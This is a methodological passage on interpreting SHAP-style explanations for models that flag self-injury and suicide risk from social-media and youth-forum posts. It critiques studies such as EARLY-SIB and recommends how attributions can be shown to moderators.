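Measured features are numbers that developers compute from a person's whole history, such as the share of words about anger or the share of activity after 9 p.m. They can reveal habits that no single post shows. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, used such features to predict hospital stays. They recruited 141 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders and 127 healthy controls, who shared their archives from Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The team turned each patient's six months of activity before a hospital stay into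 as many as 613 numbers, including 500 for individual words and phrases, 78 for word categories and nine for patterns of activity.

The best model, a logistic regression, had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.72 on the platform it was trained on, but only 0.43 on other platforms. This may be because the models relied on different features. In the SHAP rankings, models for different platforms shared on average only about five of their top 25 features. The top feature was readability on Facebook and the share of conjunctions on Twitter. Patients' Facebook posts needed about 5.6 years of schooling to understand, compared with 6.8 for controls' posts.

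The exact SHAP values may be unreliable. The Twitter data included only seven patients. The published table also gives Facebook and Instagram the same values for readability (0.761) and for quantifiers such as "few" (0.4195), which looks like a copying error.

Even if the SHAP values were perfectly accurate, it is unclear how a clinician should use them. A clinician who learns that a score is high because of the patient's simple writing has nothing specific to ask about, and could mistake a difference in education for a symptom. Late-evening activity is more useful because it could prompt a question about sleep, but the difference on Facebook was small, with 14% of patients' activity falling between 9 p.m. and midnight, compared with 12% for controls.

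Ur Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) attributed predictions to both words and measured features in *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*. Their classifier processes a post's text with BERT and a convolutional network, and also uses 45 features chosen from a pool of 5,110. They explained it using KernelSHAP with 100 background samples from the training set. Among posts with suicidal ideation, the highest average attributions were for the word "die" (0.142), a category of words about sadness (0.134) and negative sentiment (0.127).

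These inputs overlap. A single sad word can raise its own frequency, the sadness category and the sentiment score, so its effect may be spread over three bars. Switching off only one of these inputs creates a combination that no real post could produce, such as a text containing a word whose recorded frequency is zero. The paper does not specify whether the text changed along with the features.

Items are the sensible default for explaining a flag on a forum, because a moderator can read and answer them. If a long post has a high attribution, attributions for its words could then help. Measured features seem more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model has learned.

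### Adding up words to get posts

A developer who already has word attributions might add them up to get one number per post. The total over all posts is correct, but individual posts may get different shares than if the developer had calculated post attributions directly.

Suppose a score rises by 0.30 only when three particular words are all present, two of them in post A and one in post B. If the units are words, each word gets 0.10, so post A totals 0.20 and post B totals 0.10. If the units are posts, each post gets 0.15, because the score rises only when both are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the same effect for a product of three numbers. Each number gets a third of the credit, but if a method first groups two of them into one unit, those two get a quarter each and the other gets half.

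Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two calculations agree if the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. With a fixed replacement such as an empty post, the first condition is enough. EARLY-SIB doesn't meet that condition because its recurrent layer mixes information from different items.

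Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed version, which also takes longer to compute. On a forum, summing can also give a long post a larger share of a joint effect simply because it supplies more of the words. Owen values avoid the mismatch if each post is treated as a group of words.

### What takes the place of a removed post

There are at least five ways to remove a post, and they answer different questions.

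| What the model gets instead | Question the attribution answers | What may be unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the history gets shorter | What if the user had never written this? | A history with no items at all |
| An empty post | What if the user had posted without any text? | Posts without text |
| The post with its words masked | What if the text were hidden but its length were not? | Whole posts made of mask symbols |
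| An average embedding | What if this post had been average? | A list of numbers that may match no real text |
| Another user's post | How does this post differ from what others write? | Histories that combine several people |

*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) uses deletion to explain models that give one label to a collection of any size. Deletion suits posting histories well because most histories on De Kindertelefoon are short, so one that shrinks from five posts to two still looks ordinary. Deleting a word, by contrast, often leaves text that nobody would write or that means something else. For example, deleting "worried" from "I'm not worried about the exam" leaves a sentence that makes no sense, and deleting "not" reverses its meaning.

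Deleting a post may leave a reply such as "it went better than I expected" without the post it refers to. Deletion also shortens the history, and EARLY-SIB may have learned to use history length as a clue, so deleting a post could change the score regardless of its content. For a user with more than 30 items, the developer must also prevent an item previously outside the model's limit from filling the gap.

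The other options keep the length fixed but can give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. If a developer explains the model by replacing each word with a mask symbol, every attribution depends on the model's output for that symbol. The training data contained no masks, so this output depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Two models that give the same output for every real word could therefore have different explanations.

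Masking a post is also different from deleting it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) notes that masks signal hidden text to a language model. A masked post would still show that the user wrote something, and roughly how much.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested an alternative that uses a second language model to write replacements for the removed words. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model, erasing or masking words often produced text unlike its usual input, while the rewritten text stayed within the normal range. A rewritten forum post would probably read naturally too, but its attribution would depend on what the second model happened to write.

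Hase and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. This helped more than choosing a better way to remove words. A developer could do something similar for EARLY-SIB by blanking out random items during training. Blum and colleagues report that training and testing the model takes only about half an hour. The retrained model would need its own evaluation, though.

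If another user's post replaces the removed one, every individual text is real. A single replacement would be an arbitrary comparison, so developers average over many. With 100 replacements, a three-item history needs 701 model runs instead of eight. The source of the replacements also matters. EARLY-SIB's balanced training data contain a much larger share of SIB users than the forum does. Replacements from the training data should therefore give a higher base score, so the same post would tend to get a lower attribution.

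### One post, three attributions

The choice of background can change an attribution's sign. Suppose a model scores each post separately and averages the results, the method that gives Ur Rehman and colleagues their most accurate user scores. A user has two posts. Post A, about feeling left out at school, scores 0.80, and post B, about a boring weekend, scores 0.40, so the user's score is 0.60. An empty post scores 0.30, a typical post by someone else scores 0.50, and the developer has set the score for a history with no posts to 0.30.

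| What replaces a removed post | Base score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty post | 0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| A typical post by someone else | 0.50 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

B gets a positive attribution when an empty post replaces each removed post, because B scores higher than an empty post. When removed posts are not replaced, adding B to an empty history raises the score from 0.30 to 0.40, but adding it to a history containing only A lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.60. B's attribution is then the average of these two effects, −0.05.

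All three rows are correct. A moderator who reads that post B "lowered the risk score" needs to know what the post was compared with. EARLY-SIB could behave similarly because it also averages over items, although it averages vectors instead of scores.

The output for an empty history is partly arbitrary, since every user in the data has at least one item. It doesn't affect how posts rank within a history, because 1/*n* of it is subtracted from each post's Shapley value. Lowering it by 0.09, for example, raises every attribution in a three-item history by 0.03. This can change the sign of a small attribution, and for a user with a single item, the attribution shifts by the full 0.09.

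A low-scoring background also makes posts look more equally important. If the empty post scored 0 instead of 0.30, A and B would get +0.40 and +0.20, a ratio of two to one instead of five to one. Blum and colleagues found that EARLY-SIB usually relies on many items, and their background may have contributed to this result.

The explanation for a measured feature also depends on the comparison group. In Nguyen and colleagues' Facebook model, simpler writing raises the score. Someone whose posts take 6.2 years of schooling to read writes more simply than the average control but less simply than the average patient, so readability would raise this person's score in a comparison with controls and lower it in a comparison with patients.

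### Should replacements fit the posts that remain?

If a user's remaining posts are about exams, a developer could replace the removed posts with posts from anyone, or only with posts by people who also write about exams. Researchers call the approach that ignores the remaining posts interventional, and the approach that takes them into account observational or conditional.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations but approximated them with independent replacements, which are easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the approximation is the right method and the definition is wrong. Their main example is a model that uses only one of its two inputs, which always have the same value.

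In a forum version of this example, half of all users post late at night, and exactly the same users mention sleeping badly. The model outputs 1 for late-night posting and 0 otherwise. For a user who does both, the output is 1 and the base score is 0.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the two inputs. With independent replacements, late-night posting gets all of it. With conditional replacements, each input gets 0.25 even though the model doesn't use mentions of bad sleep, because everyone who mentions sleeping badly also posts late at night, so the mention alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

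Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a person's real characteristics and the numbers that a developer enters into the model. Someone could change the entry for sleep without changing anything about the person. If an attribution is meant to describe the effect of changing an input, the replacement values should not depend on the remaining inputs. The argument assumes only that the inputs determine the output, and requires no theory about what causes bad sleep.

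Critics usually object that independent replacements create impossible cases. A user who writes that they are always asleep by ten might end up with a stranger's post about being awake at 3 a.m., and the model's output for this combination may mean very little.

In practice, conditional replacements can give every input the same attribution, a problem that is especially bad for text. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this happens when every one of a person's values is unique in the data. Knowing any one value then leaves only that person to compare with, so whichever input comes first in an ordering gets the entire difference from the base score. Averaging over all orderings gives every input an equal share. Almost every forum post is unique, so if a user had three posts and a difference of 0.42, each post would get 0.14, whatever the user had written.

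A developer can avoid this by treating similar posts as equivalent, but then has to decide how similar they must be. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test on data from 442 people with diabetes, different similarity settings gave different attributions. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to unused ones. Sundararajan and Najmi instead recommend using a single chosen baseline, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for that method. The theorem makes the method's properties clear, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

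In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right approach depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set them to their average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants to change the model's decision.

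They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes the model had left out in favour of closely related ones. Independent replacements did about as well with a different model that spread its weights over related genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

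A moderator wants to know why this model flagged this user, so independent replacements seem better for flags, since conditional ones could direct the moderator to a post that had no effect on the score. Nguyen and colleagues' study is closer to the gene example because they also wanted to learn which kinds of language precede a hospital stay, and conditional attributions would be easier to defend there. Chen and colleagues add that conditional attributions can show whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out, such as age, although simpler checks for this exist.

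*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead suggests independent replacements for models that use few inputs and conditional replacements when inputs are highly correlated. One person's posts often resemble each other, so this rule would favour conditional replacements on a forum. But the resemblance doesn't change what the moderator wants to know, and deleting posts avoids most of the impossible combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach that accounts for causal effects between inputs. Using it on a forum would require knowing how each post influenced the next, which seems unrealistic.

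"Independent" replacement can mean filling several gaps from one stranger's history or using a different stranger for each gap. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model multiplies two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The base score is 0.5 if the replacements come as a pair and 0.25 if they come separately. On a forum, taking all the replacements from one stranger seems preferable, because one person's posts at least belong together.

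The names "observational" and "interventional" don't reliably show which method a study used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as observational some of the work that Chen and colleagues list as interventional, and vice versa. It also describes the choice between the two approaches as still controversial.

### Removing a post from EARLY-SIB

EARLY-SIB receives the title of a user's post twice, once with the body in its first branch and once in the string of titles and tags in its second branch. Removing the body, or even the whole post, from the first branch still leaves the title and tags in the second. For a reply, the thread's title remains.

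If the second branch never changes, the base score differs between users because it still reflects the titles of their threads. Suppose a user has a score of 0.62, and the base score is 0.30 with everything removed but 0.50 with the titles left in. The SHAP values of the items would then sum to only 0.12 instead of 0.32. A moderator who saw the short bars might conclude that the threads this user joined hardly mattered, even though their titles accounted for most of the increase from 0.30.

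One solution is to remove an item from both branches at once, so that its attribution includes the title and tags. Another is to treat the whole string of titles and tags as an extra unit. A moderator would probably prefer attributions for complete items, while a separate attribution for the string would help a developer see how much the model relies on titles that other people wrote.

Threads add another complication because their items share a title. In the made-up example that Blum and colleagues use to illustrate SHAP, the user's items include a post about changing schools and a reply under the same title. If both belong to one thread, deleting only one leaves the other's copy of the title in the string. Treating the user's contributions to a thread as one unit would solve this.

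As with the estimator, the paper does not state which background Blum and colleagues used, or whether removing an item also changed the string of titles, but their supplementary code may show both. For a new analysis, deleting whole items from both branches seems best because it leaves realistic histories. The developer could then repeat the calculation with empty posts and treat any attribution that changes sign as unreliable.

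### What a published explanation should report

The scale of the output belongs on the list as well. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs of attributions and the most important feature can differ between probabilities, log-odds and yes-or-no decisions from the same model. A reader needs at least the following to interpret or reproduce an explanation:

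- **Units:** whether they are words, items, threads or measured features, and whether the developer computed item attributions directly or added up smaller ones.
- **Removal:** what replaces a removed unit, whether the history gets shorter, and which parts of the model's input change.
- **Background data:** how many samples there are, which users they come from, what share of those users belong to the SIB class, and whether the samples depend on the inputs that remain.
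- **Output:** the scale, the base score, and the base rate in the training data.
- **Estimator:** its name, the number of model runs, and how much the attributions vary when the developer repeats the calculation.

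## Reading and presenting the contributions of posts and replies

Moderators will see a chart, some coloured text or a short paragraph next to a flag and will have to interpret it quickly. Few will know which background or estimator produced the attribution. Blum and colleagues published a chart of this kind for EARLY-SIB, which shows the ten items of a fictitious user and is easy to misread.

### Ten bars

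Each bar stands for one post or reply, and its length is the size of that item's attribution. Red bars mark items that raise the model's output, towards the class of users who later post about SIB, and blue bars mark items that lower it. Each label is P for a post or R for a reply, followed by the thread's title.

| Bar | Type and thread title (shortened) | Who wrote the title | A likely misreading |
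|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post: school is too much | The user | School is the cause of the user's distress |
| 2 | Reply: tips against self-harm? | Someone else | The user asked for the tips |
| 3 | Reply: caught with my phone at 3 a.m. | Someone else | The user is awake at 3 a.m. |
| 4 | Reply: how to study | Someone else | The user can't keep up at school |
| 5 | Reply: friends and sex | Someone else | The user feels left behind |
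| 6 | Reply: dreams that feel too real | Someone else | The user has disturbing dreams |
| 7 | Reply: parents check my phone | Someone else | The user's parents are controlling |
| 8 | Reply: in the wrong place at school | Someone else | The user is at the wrong school |
| 9 | Post: thinking about another school | The user | Wanting to move is a warning sign |
| 10 | Reply: thinking about another school | Probably the user | This is a second, separate worry |

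Bars 1 and 2 represent the most influential texts. Bar 1 shows that the post about school raised the score a lot, on average over the possible coalitions, but it doesn't show that school is the source of the user's distress. EARLY-SIB has learned which texts tend to come before SIB posts on one forum. Complaints about school might come before SIB posts for many reasons. For example, both may be common in exam season.

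A long bar doesn't mean a serious post either, because nobody rated these items for severity and the model was trained only to predict whether a SIB post came later. The length also depends on the rest of the user's history, so when two posts express the same worry, the attribution may be split between two shorter bars. Comparing bar lengths between users is risky too. Plotting software usually stretches the longest bar to fill the available width, so an attribution of +0.02 in one user's plot can look as alarming as one of +0.40 in another's.

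Readers could make a similar mistake with the colours by taking a blue bar for a protective factor in the clinical sense, such as a supportive family. A reply about homework could be blue only because users who discuss homework rarely go on to post about SIB.

Bar 2 is the most troubling. The user replied to someone who had asked for tips against self-harm, but the label makes it look as though the user had asked. The chart doesn't show the reply, which could be "talk to a teacher you trust" or "same here", and a moderator would react very differently to the two. Bars 2 to 8 all have this problem. EARLY-SIB's main branch processes the text of each reply, but the chart labels the bar with a title that the user probably didn't write. Many of these titles are in the first person, so they sound like the user's own confessions.

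A single letter, P or R, does little to stop reviewers from confusing posts with replies. In the input to EARLY-SIB's second branch, each title follows a clearer label, "User posted" or "User replied to". When Blum and colleagues removed these words, balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.69. Reviewers will surely do worse too if they aren't told who started a thread.

### Does the model rely on many items?

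One example can't show how EARLY-SIB usually behaves, so Blum and colleagues also measured how evenly it spreads its attributions. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 when one item has all of the attribution and 1 when every item has an equal share:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $p_i$ is item *i*'s share of the total. Among users with more than one item, the mean was 0.90 (standard deviation 0.13). Blum and colleagues conclude that predictions typically depend on diverse signals rather than a single dominant item.

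The measure is too forgiving to support the second half of that conclusion:

| Shares of the attribution | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten items with 10% each | 1.00 |
| One item with 37%, nine with 7% each | 0.89 |
| Three items with 56%, 22% and 22% | 0.90 |
| Two items with 68% and 32% | 0.90 |
| Two items with 90% and 10% | 0.47 |

In the second row, one item has more than five times the share of any other, and most people would call it dominant. In the fourth row, one item has more than twice the share of the other. Both histories would look typical of EARLY-SIB.

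The mean entropy of 0.90 still suggests fairly even contributions. If every way of dividing the attribution were equally likely, the average would be 0.72 for two items and 0.84 for ten. The share of the largest item, reported separately for short and long histories, would have been much easier to interpret.

Negative attributions are also a problem. Shares can't be negative and must sum to 1, but SHAP values can have either sign, and Blum and colleagues don't specify how they converted them. The choice of conversion matters a lot. The user in the earlier example has three items: post A about falling out with a friend (+0.265), reply B that mentions sleeping badly (+0.215), and reply C recommending a book (−0.060). Ignoring the signs gives an entropy of 0.87. Setting C's share to zero gives 0.63, or 0.99 if C no longer counts as an item. A softmax, a common way to turn numbers into shares,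 also gives 0.99, but it would give nearly 1 for almost any user because attributions on a probability scale are small.

The average is also a poor guide for moderators because it includes everyone with at least two items, not just flagged users. The No-SIB class contains 96% of all users, most of whom are never flagged. Explanations for flagged users could be more or less concentrated than this average.

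Blum and colleagues go further and argue that the task is too intricate for people to do at scale without such a tool. Entropy can't show this because it describes the model, not the task. For example, a useless model that gave every post the same small attribution would have an entropy of 1.

### The day before disclosure

For each user who disclosed SIB, Blum and colleagues also measured the time between the disclosure and the user's most predictive item. It was less than ten days for most users and less than one day for 23%. They take this as a sign that early prediction is urgent.

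The 23% is informative about the model only when compared with how often a randomly chosen item would fall in the same period. If someone wrote three items, 20 days, four days and five hours before disclosing, a random choice would fall within the last day a third of the time. The median history is three items, so there are often few items to choose from, and if a user has only one, it is automatically the most predictive.

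People may also post in bursts. A teenager who joins the forum on a bad evening might write two replies and then a disclosure within an hour. If 23% of users wrote all their earlier items on the last day, the published figure would be at least 23% even if SHAP picked items at random.

This comparison only requires calculating the share of each user's items that come from the last day and averaging it over users. If the average is around 20%, the 23% is almost no evidence of which items the model gives more weight. If it is 8%, EARLY-SIB gives more weight to recent items, and a further comparison with each user's latest item would show how much more.

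Even then, the figure would not show how much warning a moderator gets. The score might pass the threshold weeks before the user writes the most predictive item, or never pass it. To measure the warning time, a developer would have to run the model after each new item and record when the first flag appears.

### Five ways to show the same numbers

| Display | Useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
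| Bar chart | Finding the largest contributions | Leaves out dates and often the base score |
| Waterfall | Seeing how contributions add up to the score | The subtotals look like real scores |
| Timeline | Seeing bursts of posts and long gaps | Looks like a record of the person's condition |
| Highlighted text | Reading words in their context | Draws attention to single words |
| Written summary | Reading quickly | Can add claims and drop doubts |

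A waterfall chart starts at the base score and adds one attribution at a time. For the user with three items, it would rise from 0.20 to 0.465 with A and to 0.68 with B, then fall to 0.62 with C. This makes the arithmetic clear and shows at once that C counts against the flag. But a reader will naturally mistake 0.465 for the score with A alone, which is 0.35.

A timeline puts the same bars on a calendar, which helps a moderator notice that four of five replies came from one night. It can also be mistaken for a chart of the person's mood. All the attributions on it come from one calculation, made on the day of the flag, so taller bars in recent weeks may mean only that the model gives more weight to recent items. A line showing the score after each new item would show change better, although it would still show changes in the score rather than in the person.

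The main advantage of highlighting text is that it keeps the user's words in view. It works best when a few phrases account for most of the score. When a model uses many weak signals, the highlighting either covers most of the page in pale colour or brightly marks a few words that account for little of the score.

The median user has three items, so any chart seems excessive. A moderator can read all three in full, with a signed number beside each. Charts become more useful for users with 20 or 30 items.

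### Charts against sentences

People may understand a sentence better than a chart, regardless of what the numbers measure. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and from risk factors such as age. The study compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a form of one-at-a-time removal. Both methods took replacement values from a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex.

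In the Occlusion-1 text for one fictitious patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, heavy smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while body mass index lowered it by 2.2. These sum to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the predicted risk, because the method counts joint effects repeatedly. Each statement is still correct and easy to understand. The first, for example, means that the predicted risk would be about 1% without the difficulty swallowing.

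Rago and colleagues recruited members of the public, 94 of whom passed an attention check, and 69 medical students. Everyone saw two SHAP charts and two Occlusion-1 explanations. Half the participants got the latter as charts and half as text. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| Average self-rated understanding | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
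|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Text scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart in both groups. The Occlusion-1 chart did not, which suggests that putting the explanation in words helped more than using the simpler method. Text also scored higher than the Occlusion-1 chart among the public, but the two did about equally well among students, so the evidence that format matters more than content is weaker for students.

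The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart. The paper describes trust in SHAP charts as the lowest in both groups, but it gives the students' mean as 6.73, which is higher than their means for the other two formats. The 6.73 is probably a misprint, since the same number appears as the students' rating for understanding the text.

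The more important result comes from a test of understanding, in which participants chose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Guessing would give 25% correct. Among the public, the fitted odds correspond to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. Among the students, they correspond to about 24% and 39%. The difference between the methods was not significant in either group. Most participants could still find the most important feature, and 72% of the public sample and 86% of the students named it correctly for at least three of the four patients.

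People can find the longest bar without knowing what its length means, and feeling that they understand an explanation is poor evidence that they do. Asking a forum's moderators whether they like the new charts will therefore reveal little about whether they read them correctly.

The experiment can't fully separate format from content, because it had no SHAP explanation in text form. Rago and colleagues could not find a short sentence to describe a SHAP value fairly. The charts also differed in colour, with SHAP showing lower risk in blue and Occlusion-1 showing it in green. Finally, the participants judged patients described by a few clinical facts, which are easier to put into a sentence than a stranger's reply about dreams.

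### Letting a language model write the explanation

A language model can write fluent text about any set of posts. In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) used one to rewrite SHAP output. They entered their system in a competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. Entrants had to find evidence in Reddit posts for a suicide risk level that experts had already assigned, and could submit highlighted phrases, a short summary or both.

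The system works as follows:

1. A classifier sorts each post into one of four risk levels, from none to severe. For training, every post by a user gets that user's level.
2. SHAP finds the words that contribute to the highest risk level in the user's posts on r/SuicideWatch. The system joins nearby words into phrases and drops any phrase with fewer than two content words.
3. It sorts the phrases by length and keeps the longest ones until they reach a fixed limit.
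4. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, summarises the phrases under five headings: emotions, thoughts, social support, mental health issues and risk factors.

The highlights reached a recall of 0.850 on the competition's measure. This rose to 0.958 after Preiss and Chen excluded 14 of the 125 users, who each had at least one post from which the system had submitted no phrases. They then checked 136 highlights themselves and considered 88% acceptable, although many of these included fragments of neighbouring sentences. Of the rest, 6% had no clear bearing on suicide risk, 5% were too short to mean much, and 1% were inconsistent. Among the summaries, 39% were complete sentences, another 39% were lists that were also adequate, and only one was nonsensical.

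These are decent results for readability, but they are weaker evidence that the summaries explain the classifier, which was right only 51% of the time on a balanced test set with four levels. Even that figure may be too high, because posts by the same user could appear in both training and test data. Many people write openly about suicide on r/SuicideWatch, so a good summary of their posts may depend more on the posts than on SHAP. Preiss and Chen did not compare their system with one that summarises the posts directly, and list this as future work.

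Rewriting can usefully gather remarks from several posts under headings that clinicians already think in, such as social support. But the Sheffield design loses information at nearly every step. It sorts phrases by length, so a short phrase with the largest attribution can drop out while a long, unimportant one stays. It also drops the numbers and dates. It leaves out everything that lowered the score, because it collects only phrases that raise it.

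The prompt makes this worse by asking the language model how the phrases indicate "depressed or suicidal thoughts", which presupposes that they do. Suppose the phrases are "can't face going in on Monday" and "nobody to sit with". The summary might describe the user as isolated and hopeless about the future, although neither phrase mentions the future. If the same user also wrote "my sister makes it bearable", the summary will omit it. If the prediction is a false alarm, the summary would still be a fluent argument that the user is at risk.

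A fixed template is safer for presenting the numbers: "Without this post, the score would be 0.25, below the threshold of 0.50." A language model could still help group long histories by topic, as long as every sentence it writes links to the post behind it and the reviewer can see the user's own words.

### Quoting phrases and naming risk factors

A system can also learn from annotators which phrases support a risk level and copy those phrases from the post, without using attributions. The IEEE BigData 2026 Cup, the competition with four risk levels and 24 factors, takes this approach. Nineteen of the factors raise risk, such as hopelessness or poor social support, and five are protective, such as a sense of responsibility or a reason for living.

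Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced a task about users in their call for entries, *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, with risk levels worth 60% of the score. The entrants instead describe a task about single posts, with 40% of the score for the risk level, 30% for the phrases and 30% for the factors. The training data contain 1,635 posts by 153 people, and the test data contain 378 posts by 36 other people.

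Phrase scoring is lenient. According to *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, a predicted phrase counts as correct if it contains the annotators' phrase or lies within it, and is at most three times as long. If the annotators marked "can't cope any more", "cope any more" would count, despite meaning the opposite. A system also gets a full score for returning nothing on a post where the annotators marked nothing. The training set has 588 such posts, so a system that never returned a phrase would score 0.36 on evidence.

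The best entry scored 0.795 overall. The system in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* came third of 53 with 0.778, scoring 0.820 for risk, 0.795 for phrases and 0.705 for factors. If the test posts resemble the training posts and the system returned no phrases for posts that had none marked, its average phrase score on the posts with marked phrases was only about 0.68. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* reports 0.774 overall, so the leading entries were close.

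Such phrases may not explain the risk level. In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li, Li and Gao (2026), whose entry came ninth with 0.763, claim "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness". Their system selects only exact passages from the post, so it cannot invent a quotation, but the model that sets the risk level reads the whole post and may have relied on other phrases.

In the third-placed system, the models that pick phrases receive the predicted risk level as input, so they select evidence that fits the prediction even when it is wrong. The system also blanks the evidence whenever it predicts the lowest level. Because these design choices make the evidence agree with the prediction, that agreement gives readers little reason to trust the prediction. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same blanking rule. In its cross-validation, 37 posts from higher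 levels were wrongly assigned the lowest one. Annotators had marked evidence in every post above the lowest level, so the rule would hide the phrases that could reveal these 37 mistakes.

In another experiment in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, giving a model written definitions of the factors raised its factor score from 0.38 to 0.62. The same approach scored only 0.48 on phrases, while a model that learned from marked examples scored 0.78. The annotators' manual defines each factor but has no rule for which words justify a risk level. A high phrase score therefore seems to show mostly that a system imitates these annotators well.

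A more basic limitation of phrase extraction for EARLY-SIB's task is that the input is supposed to contain no SIB, so an accurate extractor would usually return nothing. The Cup's posts, by contrast, come from r/SuicideWatch, and annotators marked a passage in 64% of them. Named factors look more promising, because trouble at school or a lack of friends can appear in ordinary posts. The display should make plain that these factors describe the user's situation, not the model's reasoning. Rare factors need particular caution, since some had as few as eight positive training examples.

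### What to put in front of a reviewer

A useful display would let a moderator see why the user was over the threshold and what speaks against the flag. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the user with three items has just passed it:

| What the user wrote | Where | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post about falling out with a close friend | Own thread | +0.265 | 0.25 |
| Reply that mentions sleeping badly | Someone else's thread about exams | +0.215 | 0.30 |
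| Reply recommending a book | Someone else's thread about boredom | −0.060 | 0.70 |

**The base score and the threshold.** Above this table, the display should show the score (0.62), the threshold (0.50) and the base score (0.20), with a note explaining the base score, such as "the score if every post were empty". It should also show the estimated chance that this user is at risk, which is about 6% on the real forum if the model is well calibrated. The base score matters most when thread titles stay in the input, because it can then be close to the threshold before any posts are counted.

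The last column shows the model's score with each item removed, which can't be calculated from the contributions. Subtracting A's contribution from 0.62 suggests a score of 0.355 without A, but the model actually gives 0.25. Removing either A or B is enough to remove the flag. This column requires one extra run of the model per item. The display should present these as separate what-if scores, not as shares of the total.

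**The surrounding thread.** For replies, the display should show the user's own words first, then the thread's title, clearly labelled with a phrase such as "someone else's thread". One click should open the full exchange. Blum and colleagues found that giving EARLY-SIB the post that a user replied to lowered balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.72, perhaps because it diluted the user's own language. Human readers, however, need that post to understand a reply such as "same here". If the model reads titles and tags separately, their contribution should get its own row.

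Designers often deliberately leave out the evidence against a flag. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) built models that quote the passages showing a symptom of depression. They chose to explain only positive classifications because they considered explanations of negative ones less clinically relevant. That is reasonable for finding symptoms in a large collection of posts, but it suits flags poorly because the reviewer's main job is to find the false alarms.

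An alert that contains only the most predictive items has the same flaw. Items that lower the score should appear in the same list as those that raise it, in the same type size. If the list is cut short, a final row should give the combined contribution of the remaining items. Plus and minus signs should accompany the colours, since some reviewers can't tell red from green; three of Rago and colleagues' 69 students reported colour blindness.

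Negative attributions show only what lowered this model's score, so they can miss other evidence against a flag. A post thanking everyone and describing a better week might have an attribution near zero, or even a positive one. The moderator should read the user's whole history if it is short. For longer histories, the display could list the most recent items regardless of their attributions, including any outside the model's limit of 30.

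## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if it looks reasonable to the person reading it. Explanations often have only one of these properties. For example, a list of a user's saddest posts would be a plausible explanation for almost any flag, even if the model had used only thread titles.

An attribution can mislead a moderator in three different ways, and each needs its own remedy:

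| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is noisy | A post ranks first in one run and fourth in the next | Use more model runs, or calculate exactly |
| The value is exact but answers a different question | The moderator wants to know whether the flag depends on one post, but SHAP gives that post's average effect over all coalitions | Run the model without the post |
| The explanation is faithful, but the model relies on the wrong thing | A post gets a high attribution because of its tag | Change the model or its training data |

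### Running the calculation again

Repeating the calculation with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the estimator's random choices) shows whether the same items come out on top.

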